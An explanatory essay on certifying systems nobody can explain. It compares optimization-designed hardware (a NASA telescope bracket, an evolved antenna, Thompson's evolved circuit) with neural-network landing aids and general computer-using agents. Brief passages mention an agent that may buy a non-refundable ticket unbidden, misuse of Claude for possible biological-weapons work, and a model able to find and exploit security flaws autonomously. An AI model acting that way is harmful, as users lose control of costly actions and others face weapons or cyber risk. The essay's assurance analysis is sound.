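# Certifying AI systems that nobody can explain: lessons from optimization-designed parts

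## What it means to certify something nobody can explain

Certification is a formal decision, by an authority or an independent body, that people may use a product for a stated purpose. Qualification comes first and is mostly the maker's job. It means showing by evidence that a part, or the process that produces it, meets its requirements. Glaessgen, Gorelik and colleagues (2026) make roughly this distinction for aircraft parts in *Computational Materials for Qualification and Certification (CM4QC) Strategy Document*. They treat qualification as a company's engineering work and certification as a procedure under a regulator's rules, though they add that industry and agencies use both words in several senses. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the goal of qualification in *Qualification for Additive Manufacturing Materials, Processes, and Parts* as having enough data to demonstrate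 that a material or process will function as expected; the goal does not include explaining why it functions.

Usually somebody can explain a certified product, because a person designed it and knows what each feature is for. But optimization algorithms now give some metal parts features that no designer chose. Neural networks raise the same difficulty in software, because their behavior comes from numerical weights fitted to data and not from written rules. Engineers have found ways to approve the optimized parts, and companies would like regulators to approve the networks. How much of the engineers' method applies to networks depends on what exactly nobody can explain in each case.

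### The bracket, the runway network and the agent

The bracket is part of EXCITE, a balloon-borne telescope for studying planets around other stars. The bracket holds a small assembly that steers light from the telescope towards a camera and a detector. McClelland (2022) lists its requirements in *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing*. It must bolt to the telescope at three points and to the assembly at four, keep clear of the light path, and weigh about 0.2 kilograms. It must hold the 1.35-kilogram assembly through a parachute shock of ten times gravity vertically and three times sideways. Its lowest natural frequency must be above 100 hertz so that the instrument's refrigerator does not make it resonate.

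An engineer enters all this into commercial design software, marking the surfaces the part must keep and the volumes it must stay out of. The software then runs topology optimization. It divides a solid model of the part into many small elements and computes the stress in each one under the stated loads, using finite element analysis, the standard way of checking any structure. Elements under low stress contribute little, so the algorithm removes them, computes the stresses again and removes more. On NASA's podcast *Small Steps, Giant Leaps* (2022), McClelland says the software completes about one iteration a minute, while a human designer and analyst working together complete one every week or two. The remaining material looks like bone. Designing the EXCITE bracket this way took half an hour of one engineer's time and about an hour of computing. Its stiffness-to-weight ratio was more than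 three times that of the best design two experienced engineers had produced in two days, excluding their last attempt, which no workshop could readily make.

The runway-finding network takes an image from a camera on an approaching aircraft and returns only the positions of the runway's four corners in that image. Conventional software then computes the aircraft's position and orientation from the corners and the camera's calibration. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes this process step by step. According to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023), the US Federal Aviation Administration and the company Daedalean flight-tested such a system, partly to learn whether it could stand in for other navigation aids when GPS fails. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin,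 Bruvik and colleagues (2026) point out that the runway may be less than ten pixels wide in the image, and that an error of more than two pixels can shift the computed position by hundreds of meters.

The network learns to find runway corners from example images, without anyone describing to it what a corner looks like. It is a long series of simple arithmetic operations, and the weights are the numbers that determine what those operations do to an image. During training, a program feeds in an image whose true corner positions are known, measures the error in the network's answer, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and moves on to the next images. Valentin and colleagues started from a network already trained on general photographs and went through their runway images thirty times. After training, the developers freeze the weights and use the network on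 new images, a phase called inference. In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), of the aviation company Xwing, make the freeze a condition of their whole approach, because a network that kept learning in flight would no longer be the one that was tested.

Training and topology optimization are more alike than the weights and struts they produce. In both, people state a goal and an algorithm adjusts many small quantities until the score improves. Nobody picks those quantities individually.

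The third case is a general-purpose agent that operates a computer. It combines a large language model, which is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, with software that lets it press buttons on a screen and string actions together. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes the range of uses as basically any task that a person now does sitting at a computer, such as making travel reservations. If a user asks the agent to book a trip to a conference, it may open any of dozens of websites, whose prices, pop-ups and conditions can change daily, and it may end up buying a non-refundable ticket or writing to a hotel. The runway network always receives an image and returns four points, but the agent's behavior is open-ended, meaning that nobody can list its tasks, inputs and actions in advance. Even a correct result is hard to specify,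 because the cheapest flight may be the wrong one for reasons the user never mentioned.

### No design rationale, no predictive theory

People who call a product unexplained may mean that nobody can give a design rationale for it (why is this strut here?) or that nobody has a predictive theory of it (what will it do under a new load?). A product can lack one and still have the other.

The human engineers' version of the EXCITE bracket had two flat plates joined by ribs, with pockets cut into it. The ribs were there for stiffness and the pockets to save weight. Nobody decided to put any particular strut in the optimized bracket, so there is no similar reason for it. The algorithm left material where the stresses were, but that is true of every strut and so explains little about any one of them. The same goes for the spacecraft antenna in NASA's *Evolved Antenna*, which an evolutionary algorithm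 gave a shape that most human designers would never think of. McClelland says of the optimized shapes that "once you see them, they make sense", and an experienced engineer can often see how the load travels through one, so the difference may be smaller than it sounds. But the engineer is interpreting the shape after the fact, and a plausible interpretation is weaker evidence than a record of what somebody intended.

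Engineers do have a theory that predicts how the bracket will behave. The laws of mechanics apply to a piece of aluminum however its shape was designed, so an engineer can run the same stress calculation on an optimized bracket as on a conventional one, even for loads that nobody has yet applied. When McClelland vibrated three of the brackets, the lowest natural frequency of each was within 3% of the calculated value. The strength predictions were much less accurate. The brackets generally failed at loads more than 200% above the prediction, probably, McClelland thinks, because the calculation assumed that the peak stress at a single point determined when a bracket would fail. The machined bracket was also stronger than the printed ones, although the calculation had predicted the opposite. He tentatively attributes this to the material data, which were good for the machined alloy but came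 from manufacturers' data sheets for the printed alloys. An engineer can still identify the probable causes of these errors, and the large one was on the safe side because the brackets held more than predicted.

The runway network largely lacks both. Developers of aviation software normally provide a rationale by following the standard DO-178, which requires them to trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. Gariel and colleagues explain that this doesn't work for the network because its behavior depends on a large set of weights, none of which corresponds to a particular requirement.

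The missing theory is one that would predict how well the network will do on a kind of image no one has tried, such as a runway under patchy snow. Anyone who has the weights and an image can already run the network and get its exact output. Gariel and colleagues contrast this with radar, where physics describes every step from the emitted pulse to the detected object, so engineers can build up an analysis from the parts. With a camera and a network, they can only train the whole and measure its performance statistically. Valentin and colleagues found that their network missed the corners by an average of 1.6 pixels in its training images and 4.4 pixels in images it had not seen. The median error on the unseen images was only 1.9 pixels, so the high average came mostly from a minority of hard images in which the runway was partly hidden or out of frame.

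Closing this gap would take mechanistic understanding, which means knowing how a thing's internal workings produce its behavior well enough to predict untested cases. Engineers have this understanding of the bracket, even though nobody designed the part in the usual sense. A research field called mechanistic interpretability is trying to gain it for neural networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reviews cases in which researchers traced a behavior to a circuit, a small group of components that jointly produce it. In one case, a language model completes a sentence with the right one of two names, and the circuit has identifiable parts that detect the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other. Networks are therefore not complete black boxes. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) looks to a future theory to explain how such mechanisms form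 during training.

The results so far fall well short of what an engineer can do with a bracket. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the main shortcomings. An analysis may find one mechanism behind a behavior and miss others that contribute, and finding a mechanism does not guarantee that anyone can control the behavior. The runway network built by Valentin and colleagues shows a related limit, which is that knowing something true about the inside of a network is not enough to tell how well it will work. They broke the network's internal signals down into 512 recurring patterns and separated those that appeared about equally in all four of their image sources ("content", such as runway edges) from those that depended on the source ("style", such as the color palette of one satellite service). About 82% of the weight in the network's final step fell on content, which is reassuring.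 But the share was 80% in a second network that lacked the earlier training on photographs, and that difference is too small to mean anything. The second network's average error on unseen images was 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the first, and they acknowledge that the content score cannot account for this difference in performance.

The distance is even greater for the agent. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, most current methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one specific token, which is a word or piece of a word. Booking a single trip can involve thousands of tokens.

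### What an approval can rest on instead

Approval without a full explanation relies on control of the process that makes the product, tests of the product, and limits on its use. NASA's (2021) standard for 3D-printed spaceflight hardware includes all three. The manufacturer must qualify the metal powder, the machine settings and the later treatment of the part together. After a successful review, the responsible engineering organization freezes this process and must approve any change to it. Tests cover both the parts and small specimens from the same print run. Reviewers certify that a design meets the requirements of an intended mission, which limits its use. For example, certifying a bracket for a 1.35-kilogram assembly on a balloon does not certify it for a rocket engine.

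Gariel and colleagues propose counterparts for a network. Developers would keep a version history of the data, the training code and the resulting weights. They would test the final network on a separate set of images, preferably from an independent party and at least from different flights. They would also list the network's operating conditions, including location, weather, time of day and type of camera. Gariel and colleagues use the example of a network that spots other aircraft, but they expect the reasoning to hold for runways. For the agent, nobody can complete the list of conditions, because its behavior is open-ended.

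Mechanics also lets engineers use a few tests to predict how the bracket will behave under many other loads. NASA expects them to put measured material properties into a structural analysis and compute the margin that remains before failure. Engineers have no comparable way to predict the network's performance on one runway image from its performance on another.

### Whether tests and controls can suffice

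Engineers disagree about how far certification can rely on the three supports. Gariel and colleagues are willing to treat a trained network as a black box that maps inputs to outputs. They argue that existing explanation techniques give less insight into networks than ordinary software offers, and that formal proof methods do not yet scale to the large networks that computer vision needs. Their goal is for acceptable performance on test images to imply acceptable performance in service, provided the images cover the operating conditions well enough. They claim only that the steps in their framework will increase the confidence of the applicant and the regulator.

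Valentin and colleagues argue that aviation's safety record depends on specifying and understanding every step of a component, and that tests on held-out images cannot make up for losing that understanding and specification. A network may do well on such images because it has learned what runways look like or has picked up some accidental regularity in the data, and we cannot tell which from the score alone. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise insist that "testing is not enough". But Valentin and colleagues concede that a full account of a modern network is currently out of reach, and they ask only for evidence from inside the network that it meets certain necessary conditions.

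Both sides can cite the optimized bracket. It shows that engineers can do without a design rationale, which supports those who would rely on tests and controls. But engineers also have a theory that predicts how the bracket will behave under new loads, and the other side does not want to give up that kind of understanding.

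## How an unexplained part is approved for flight

### The antenna on Space Technology 5

On March 22, 2006, NASA launched the three satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission, which measured how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetic surroundings and tested new technology in orbit. Each satellite was about half a meter across, weighed roughly 25 kilograms with fuel, and had one antenna on top and another underneath. The mission's managers had hired a contractor to design the antenna by conventional methods. In parallel, Linden, Hornby and colleagues, a group based partly at NASA's Ames Research Center, designed one with evolutionary algorithms, and NASA approved it for flight. The group calls it the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

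*An Evolved Antenna for Deployment on NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* lists the electrical, weight and size requirements for the orbit NASA first planned, a long ellipse about 35,000 kilometers above the Earth. The antenna's gain, which measures how strongly it radiates in a given direction, had to be at least 0 dBic at every angle from 40 to 80 degrees off its axis, all the way around. An ideal antenna that radiates circularly polarized waves equally in all directions has a gain of 0 dBic. The voltage standing wave ratio measures how much signal bounces back where the cable joins the antenna, and a perfect match gives 1. It had to be under 1.2 at the transmitting frequency of 8,470 megahertz, so that less than 1% of the power comes back, and under 1.5 at the receiving frequency of about 7,209 megahertz. The antenna also needed an input impedance of 50 ohms, had to weigh less than 165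 grams and had to fit in a cylinder about 15 centimeters tall and 15 wide.

An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidate designs, keeps and varies the better ones, and repeats this over many generations. The group used two such algorithms, as Lohn, Hornby and Linden explain in *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (2008). One could produce only unbranched arms. The other could produce branched arms because it represented an arm as a tree of instructions, such as adding a wire of a certain length or turning by a certain angle. In both cases the engineers had decided beforehand that the antenna would have four identical arms, a quarter turn apart. The algorithm designed one arm and the software copied it three times.

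A simulator used the equations of the electromagnetic field to calculate how each candidate would radiate. The branching algorithm's score multiplied three penalties, for the standing wave ratio, for errors in gain across the required angles, and for the number of angles at which the gain fell below the minimum. The score kept improving as the standing wave ratio fell to 1.1, which was better than the mission needed. Linden and colleagues built a similar margin into the score for a later satellite antenna, reasoning that simulation is never completely accurate. The Space Technology 5 satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths across and took a lot of computation to simulate, so designers typically simplified the model by replacing the satellite with a flat sheet of metal, either infinite or finite.

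The group therefore had to build and measure the antennas the algorithms had designed. The two algorithms' best antennas performed about equally well, and both were comparable to the contractor's.

An evolved antenna was already in flight qualification, the testing that shows whether hardware is fit for launch and for work in space, when a change of launch vehicle put the satellites into a much lower orbit. The new orbit added a requirement for a gain of at least −5 dBic, about a third of the ideal antenna's strength, from 0 to 40 degrees off the axis. The four-armed antenna could not meet it, and the engineers could explain why. The arms' symmetry, the one feature the engineers had chosen themselves, prevents the antenna from radiating along its axis, whatever the shape of the arms.

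The engineers switched to a single arm. They also ruled out branching, because branched wires had proved hard to make precisely enough. Since the satellites spin about 40 times a minute, the engineers replaced one of the penalties with a penalty for gain that varied around the axis. Within a month, according to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, they had designed two new antennas and built and tested prototypes. NASA approved one of the two after tests in an anechoic chamber at its Goddard Space Flight Center confirmed that it met the requirements. An anechoic chamber is a room whose walls absorb stray radio waves.

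On a mock-up of the satellite, a pair of the contractor's antennas was 38% efficient, a pair of evolved antennas was 93% efficient, and a pair with one of each was 80% efficient. Three copies of the approved design flew until June 30, 2006.

NASA approved the antenna without an explanation of why the wire bends where it does. The requirements cover two frequencies and a range of angles, and engineers can measure an antenna across all of them in one room. The simulator was as reliable for a strange shape as for a familiar one because the field equations apply to any wire. But the approval was narrow. An antenna well on its way to qualification became useless to the mission even though the antenna itself had not changed.

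### Ranking a printed part by what happens if it fails

Approving a load-bearing metal part takes more steps, because engineers can predict less about its future from measuring it once. A crack too small to notice can grow over thousands of load cycles. If the part is 3D-printed, the metal is also new, because the machine makes the material and the part together. In one method, laser powder bed fusion, a laser melts metal powder one thin layer at a time.

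NASA's *Additive Manufacturing Requirements for Spaceflight Systems* (NASA-STD-6030, 2021) sets 115 requirements for 3D-printed parts, mainly for crewed missions. It leaves design practice to the engineers, so a bracket shaped by an optimizer goes through the same procedure as one drawn by a person. NASA wrote the standard for spacecraft rather than balloons, but a bracket like EXCITE's can still illustrate the procedure.

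The organization responsible for the part classifies it by the consequences of its failure. A part belongs in Class A if its failure could cause severe injury or major damage, or if the mission depends on it. Class C is for parts whose failure hardly matters. These must meet ten criteria, including that failure creates no hazard and causes the crew at most a minor inconvenience. All other parts are Class B. If losing the assembly that steers the telescope's light would end the mission, the bracket would be in Class A. NASA does not allow certain parts in Class A applications, including any that are made of plastic or have printed screw threads, because it considers the technology too immature.

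Two further assessments divide Classes A and B into four subclasses each. One rates how close the loads on the part come to what it can withstand. To get a low rating, a metal part must have a margin against each of several kinds of failure, including breaking, permanent bending, fatigue from repeated loads, crack growth, and creep, which is slow stretching under sustained load. For example, the repeated stress may be at most 80% of the level below which fatigue failure is unlikely, or 60% if the part still has its rough printed surface.

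The other assessment assigns points for difficulties in printing the part. A part gets five points, enough for a high-risk rating, if inspectors cannot reliably examine all of its surfaces and interior and no adequate load test is possible. Walls or protrusions thinner than eight passes of the laser add two more. The slender, bone-like struts that an optimizer tends to produce could easily add to a part's score.

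The ranking uses a lot of physical knowledge. Engineers can list in advance the ways a metal part is likely to fail, and they use stress analysis to determine how close this one comes to each.

### Fixing the machine settings and the metal

NASA requires the producer to freeze the manufacturing process for each individual machine, identified by its serial number. The frozen process includes the powder's chemistry and particle sizes, limits on how often the producer may reuse leftover powder, the laser's power and speed, the layer thickness, the gas flow, the machine's software version and any treatment after printing. Parts in Class A and in the two most demanding subclasses of Class B normally undergo hot isostatic pressing, which uses heat and gas pressure to close voids in the metal. A companion standard that NASA (2026) recently revalidated covers machine upkeep and calibration, and operator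 training.

The printer's settings must stay fixed during printing. NASA's standard does not cover printers that adjust their own settings in response to sensor readings. To approve one, engineers would also have to qualify the adjusting algorithm and establish the quality of the metal separately for every part design.

To qualify a process for Class A parts, the producer prints a standard set of specimens, some at the extremes of the permitted settings. Engineers cut specimens open and examine at least six square centimeters of metal under a microscope. They look for unmelted powder, small cracks, and pores wider than a tenth of a millimeter. NASA treats such defects as grounds for concern even when they do not measurably weaken the metal, because they point to a poorly controlled process. The producer then tests at least 39 more specimens mechanically. It pulls 21 apart, including six at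 the high and low temperatures of interest. It loads another 15 repeatedly and uses three to measure how well the metal resists crack growth. For Class C parts, pulling six specimens apart is enough.

Engineers use metallurgy to decide what goes on these lists. They know that the powder and the laser settings affect the metal's fine structure, which affects its strength and how long it lasts under repeated loads. Without that knowledge, they would not know which settings to freeze or what to look for under the microscope.

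### Witness specimens and strength values

Qualification shows what a machine could do when the producer tested it. For evidence about a later build, engineers rely on witness specimens, which are test pieces printed alongside the part and tested in its place, often to destruction. For a Class A part in the highest-risk subclass, a one-off build includes six bars to pull apart, two for fatigue tests, two for examining the metal's structure, one for chemical analysis and one full-height specimen in reserve. In this subclass, the producer must also set aside one extra part to evaluate for every six that will fly.

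Engineers use a simple statistical model to compare the results with the normal performance of specimens from the same process. This is stricter than a minimum strength requirement, because a bar may be strong enough for the job and still fall outside the usual range, which would suggest that something about the machine has changed. A producer with a steady record can print four bars for pull tests instead of six, but only if it has at least 30 results from ten or more recent builds and has printed a larger set of check specimens within the past 60 days.

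Engineers can test a plain bar in place of an oddly shaped strut because the same laser melted the same powder for both, and they went through the same heat treatment. The metal in the two should therefore be much the same, and engineers can use mechanics to account for the difference in shape. When the comparison is doubtful, as with the very thin walls of a heat exchanger, the producer can print a small section of the real geometry next to the part and cut that open instead. NASA acknowledges that, in either case, witness specimens reveal changes that affect a whole build but can miss a fault that was brief or confined to one spot.

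Specimen tests also supply the strength figures for the stress analysis. For Class A and B parts, engineers use a strength that nearly all of the metal should reach, which is lower than the average. A fully established set of figures must draw on at least five lots of powder and ten builds, so that it reflects ordinary variation. Engineers then correct the figures for conditions in the actual part, such as temperature, rough surfaces or thin sections.

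NASA does not let engineers use strength values from a printing process that was controlled differently. Such data may be why McClelland's calculation misjudged the printed EXCITE brackets. A sound stress analysis can still give a wrong answer if the material data are poor.

### Inspecting, loading and recording

Before production starts, the producer prints a trial part with the final settings and cuts it up. Engineers measure it inside and out and test samples of its metal, concentrating on the places where printing was most likely to go wrong. They look for problems caused by the part's geometry, which separate test specimens might not show.

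Inspectors examine flight parts with methods that do no damage, such as X-ray imaging. For Class A parts, they must inspect the entire surface and volume and document any places they cannot reach. If a part's safety depends on cracks staying small, they must show that their method finds any crack large enough to make the part unsafe. That size is calculated using fracture mechanics, the theory of how cracks grow under load. NASA requires inspection because it judges that no set of manufacturing controls can yet rule out every way printing can go wrong.

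Some printers have sensors that monitor the metal as it melts, and producers want to use the readings as proof of quality. NASA allows this only after the monitoring has been qualified like any other inspection method. It expects a thorough understanding of the physics behind the measurement and proof that the signal and the defect are causally connected. Somebody therefore has to explain why a sensor reading means that a strut in the bracket is sound, even though nobody has to explain why the strut is there.

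Every Class A and B part then has to carry a test load somewhat above its service load, unless NASA accepts a reason for skipping the test. Engineers also need stress analysis to know which regions the test has proved, because pulling on a bracket may load one strut heavily and another hardly at all. For all of Class A and the upper half of Class B, NASA also requires qualification tests showing that the design can perform its mission over its whole life. NASA does not accept analysis alone, because the design process is still new and the part may fail in a way nobody anticipated.

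Finally, the producer records each build. A serial number links every Class A and B part to its build, its position in the machine and its lots of powder. If anybody takes a design file out of the controlled system, a cryptographic hash shows whether it has changed. An unplanned interruption of the printing or an unplanned change to the file on the machine counts as a nonconformance, and engineers must document it and decide what to do with the part. NASA's reason is that each run of the process is likely to be unique in some way. When something goes wrong, engineers can use the records to trace the problem to a physical cause, such as a batch of powder or a faulty heat treatment.

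NASA also reviews a production plan, which must include a rationale for the part's structural integrity. The approval therefore includes an explanation of why the part will hold, based on the process controls, inspections, load tests and analysis.

### A circuit that worked outside its designers' model

This procedure works because the engineers' model of the part includes the effects the part depends on. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex produced a circuit for which that was not true. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) gives a full account of the experiment, which he presented at a conference in 1996.

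Thompson used a reconfigurable chip, an array of small logic cells whose functions and connections depend on the contents of a memory. An evolutionary algorithm could set the 1,800 bits of memory that controlled a block of ten by ten cells. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by putting out a steady 0 volts for one and 5 volts for the other. Thompson provided no clock, which would have made the task easy, and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, about a hundred thousand times shorter than the periods the circuit had to distinguish.

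Thompson tested each candidate on the real chip instead of in a simulator. His equipment loaded the candidate's bits into the chip, fed it ten half-second bursts of tone and measured the output. The algorithm ran for 5,000 generations of 50 candidates each, which took two to three weeks. The final circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value and checked whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary. Several of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he fixed them, in one case much worse. He suggested that they might influence their neighbors through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which. The chip's makers had intended its cells to behave as logic gates, with outputs of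 0 or 1, but in the evolved circuit they acted as groups of transistors with continuously varying voltages.

The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C that the chip had experienced during evolution, centered on roughly 31 °C. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker for one of the two tones. The circuit had no clock, so its timing depended on physical properties of the silicon that change with temperature.

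Thompson also loaded the final population into a different block of cells on the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, although the new cells were nominally identical. Another member of the population performed almost perfectly there, and after 100 more generations the algorithm recovered full performance. He suspected that a second chip might cause similar trouble, but he did not try one in this experiment.

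An engineer who reviewed this circuit using the standard model of the chip would have gone wrong in several ways. They would have dismissed some necessary cells as irrelevant based on the wiring diagram, and a list of failure modes drawn from digital logic would have omitted interference between unconnected cells. Tests at the original experiment's temperatures would have found nothing wrong. A copy in another part of the chip would have been poor evidence about the original, which is a serious problem for anyone relying on witness specimens. Only tests under different conditions revealed that the circuit depended on temperature and location, and an engineer has to suspect such a dependence before deciding to test for it.

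The antenna group was in a safer position because its algorithm could exploit only what the simulator computed. If it had exploited an error in the simulator, the chamber measurements would probably have revealed the error. Thompson's algorithm could use any behavior of the silicon, including behavior that engineers had not modeled. The laws of physics still governed the circuit, but he thought it impractical to write down and use all the equations a designer would need. The runway network is more like this circuit than like the bracket, because its training can also pick up accidental regularities.

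As a remedy, Thompson proposed evolving the next circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring each candidate on all of them. He thought the resulting circuit would probably generalize better, but he did not promise success, because nobody could test the circuits under every combination of conditions.

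## Stating what an AI system must do and how often it may fail

Although nobody fully understood Thompson's tone circuit, anyone could check whether it worked, because each tone had to produce a definite voltage. Before gathering evidence to approve a product, evaluators need a requirement they can check in the same way. They also need to set a tolerable failure rate, because no product works every time.

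The requirement for the EXCITE bracket fits on a page. It would list the minimum natural frequency, the metal's temperature range, how many flights or vibration cycles the bracket must last, and the loads, such as a vertical pull of about 130 newtons from the parachute shock. It would also state the consequence of breaking, which determines the part's class under NASA's standard. Engineers working to that standard control the failure rate indirectly, by assuming a conservative strength and keeping the loads well below it. The page is short because the bracket does only one thing, and an engineer can measure or calculate every item on it.

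### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators state how often a system may fail, and they set stricter limits as the consequences get worse. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) reports that US guidance for small airplanes allows a minor failure once in a thousand flight hours. A minor failure slightly reduces safety margins, slightly increases the crew's workload or causes passengers discomfort.

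A catastrophic failure would prevent an airplane from continuing to fly and landing safely. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) derive the maximum acceptable rate of such failures from a rule that none should be expected during the total operational life of all airplanes of a given type. The airplanes of a modern type make between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each, for a total of 150 million to 1.5 billion hours. For a catastrophic failure to be unlikely in that time, the rate must be no more than about one in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. This is a round figure, and at exactly that rate we would expect 0.15 failures at the low end of that range of hours and 1.5 at the high end.

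Bloomfield and Rushby use this figure in a scale of assurance, meaning justified confidence that failures will stay below a stated rate. Weak assurance supports a rate of about one in a thousand, modest assurance one in a million and strong assurance one in a billion. They suggest an exceptional level of one in a trillion for AI systems that might threaten humanity's existence. They call these rates speculative, because the right rate depends on how many copies of a system are in use, how people use them and what harm they can do.

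Public opinion also affects how often a system may fail. One death per billion miles would make self-driving cars about ten times safer than human drivers in the United States. But Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought a tenfold improvement was far from enough. About 3,200 people die in German traffic each year, and he said that even 320 deaths from driverless cars would be a disaster.

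Meeting a strict target does little good if the requirement overlooks a hazard. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say they know of no modern aircraft accident caused by a failure to check the system properly against its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to flaws in the requirements. Before the fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, for example, nobody had adequately addressed the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

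### From a system target to an error rate for the network

Aviation regulators have so far set failure rates only for hardware. For software, they require a more rigorous development process when a fault would have worse consequences. But a trained network will get some images wrong no matter how careful its developers are, and Pai expects regulators to require a failure rate for it as well.

It may seem odd to give a failure rate to a network with frozen weights, which always returns the same answer for the same image. The randomness comes from the images. Let Pr(x) be the probability of meeting image x in service, and let W(x) be 1 if the network gets that image wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then

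P(failure) = Σ W(x) · Pr(x),

where the sum runs over all possible images. The same network can therefore have a different failure rate at a different airport.

For the runway network, somebody first has to decide how large an error counts as a miss. Errors above two pixels can shift the computed position a long way, but a two-pixel limit would probably count almost half of the results as misses, because the network that Valentin and colleagues built had a median error just below two pixels on unseen images. The same pixel error matters more when the runway is far away and small in the image, so the limit should come from the position error the pilots can tolerate at each distance. Engineers also need separate limits for a wrong answer and for no answer, because a crew that receives no position at least knows that it has none.

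Pai shows how to do the next step for a simpler network, which looks for No Entry signs while an airplane taxis. If the network misses a sign, the crew gets no warning. The pilots should see the sign anyway, so the failure counts as minor and may occur at most once in a thousand flight hours. Engineers divide this allowance among the system's components using a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine to cause a larger one. The share for failing to detect a sign is 4 in 10,000 flights. Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 taxi operations, mainly because an airplane encounters two signs on an average flight.

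The network has several chances to find each sign. At the maximum taxi speed of 30 knots, the pilot's three-second reaction time and the braking distance leave it roughly a second, in which it processes 12 images. Conventional software then confirms the sign if the network found it in at least six of them, so the system fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the chance of a miss in one image and the images are independent, the probability of failure is

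P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to pick i images out of 12. This equals 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai leaves some margin and requires the network to miss the sign in at most one image in ten.

A strict target for the system has become a lenient one for the network because the calculation assumes that errors in different images are independent. But glare that hides a sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. If all 12 images succeeded or failed together, a network that missed one image in ten would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target. By the same formula, even a target of one in a billion would allow the network to miss 2% of images, and it would be reckless to approve a landing system on that basis.

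Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting the requirement as long as developers check the finished system on realistic sequences of images. That check has to include the target for the whole system, because a network whose misses come in clusters can meet the limit for single images and still miss too many signs. The derivation also ignores false alarms, which makes the requirement more optimistic than it should be. Pai leaves networks that return positions, like the runway network, to future work.

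### Why image content resists specification

Although developers can define a runway by its coordinates, they can't define in terms of pixels which images show one, including those with worn paint, wet asphalt or a cloud's shadow across the threshold. If they could, they might write a conventional program and not need a network. Instead, they give the network labeled examples, and any gap or error in the examples becomes a gap or error in the specification. Bloomfield and Rushby add that training takes so many examples that developers often use another AI system to label them, so nobody can assume the labels are high quality.

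Listing the conditions and objects that the network must handle helps, but some things fit no list well. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car's sensor systems classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and unknown, and the software never determined where she was heading. They blame a particularly poor method of combining the sensors, but a person walking a bicycle also falls between the obvious categories.

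Some of what people need from a system never gets written into its requirements. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) recalls a chemical plant that had brought its data together in a central control room. This gave the company less control than it expected. Experienced operators had been anticipating problems by noticing a new smell or a change of sound as they walked through the plant, which they could no longer do from the control room.

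### An agent has no list of tasks

Engineers normally use hazard analysis, a systematic search for circumstances that could lead to harm, to find out what a requirement must prevent. In one common method, they ask what would happen if each output were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that for AI, engineers may also need to ask what would happen if an output "is a lie", "is biased" or "is offensive".

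They think this can work for an AI system with a specific function. Engineers can identify many of the hazards from the function and its surroundings, and find more by imagining how an incompetent or malicious person would do the same job. For a general-purpose model, they would have to consider every function people might ask it to perform and every place people might use it.

A failure rate must also be stated per unit of activity, such as a flight hour or a taxi operation. Those units are reasonably uniform, but an agent's tasks range from renaming a file to arranging a company's travel for a year, so one failure in a thousand tasks could be trivial or ruinous depending on which task fails.

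Even for a single task, people may disagree about whether the agent failed. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, in October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values. The most basic is being faithful to what people intend. The others are avoiding harm, being honest and open, leaving people in charge of their own decisions, and showing care. Models should understand what people intend and value, not simply follow instructions literally. We would want a human assistant to behave that way too, but a tester can't count violations without first judging what the user intended and how much care was enough. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

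An agent can also do harm by giving a user exactly what they asked for. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* describes five cases in which scientists used Anthropic's Claude models for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts, although it could not establish that the scientists intended harm. It noted that the same information could help somebody develop a vaccine. Testing whether the models' answers were correct would not have revealed the problem.

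### Capability thresholds in place of requirements

Developers of general-purpose models use capability thresholds instead. A threshold describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do, and if the developer concludes that a model can do it, the developer must apply stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls these rules "if-then" commitments.

OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold is called Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at this level.

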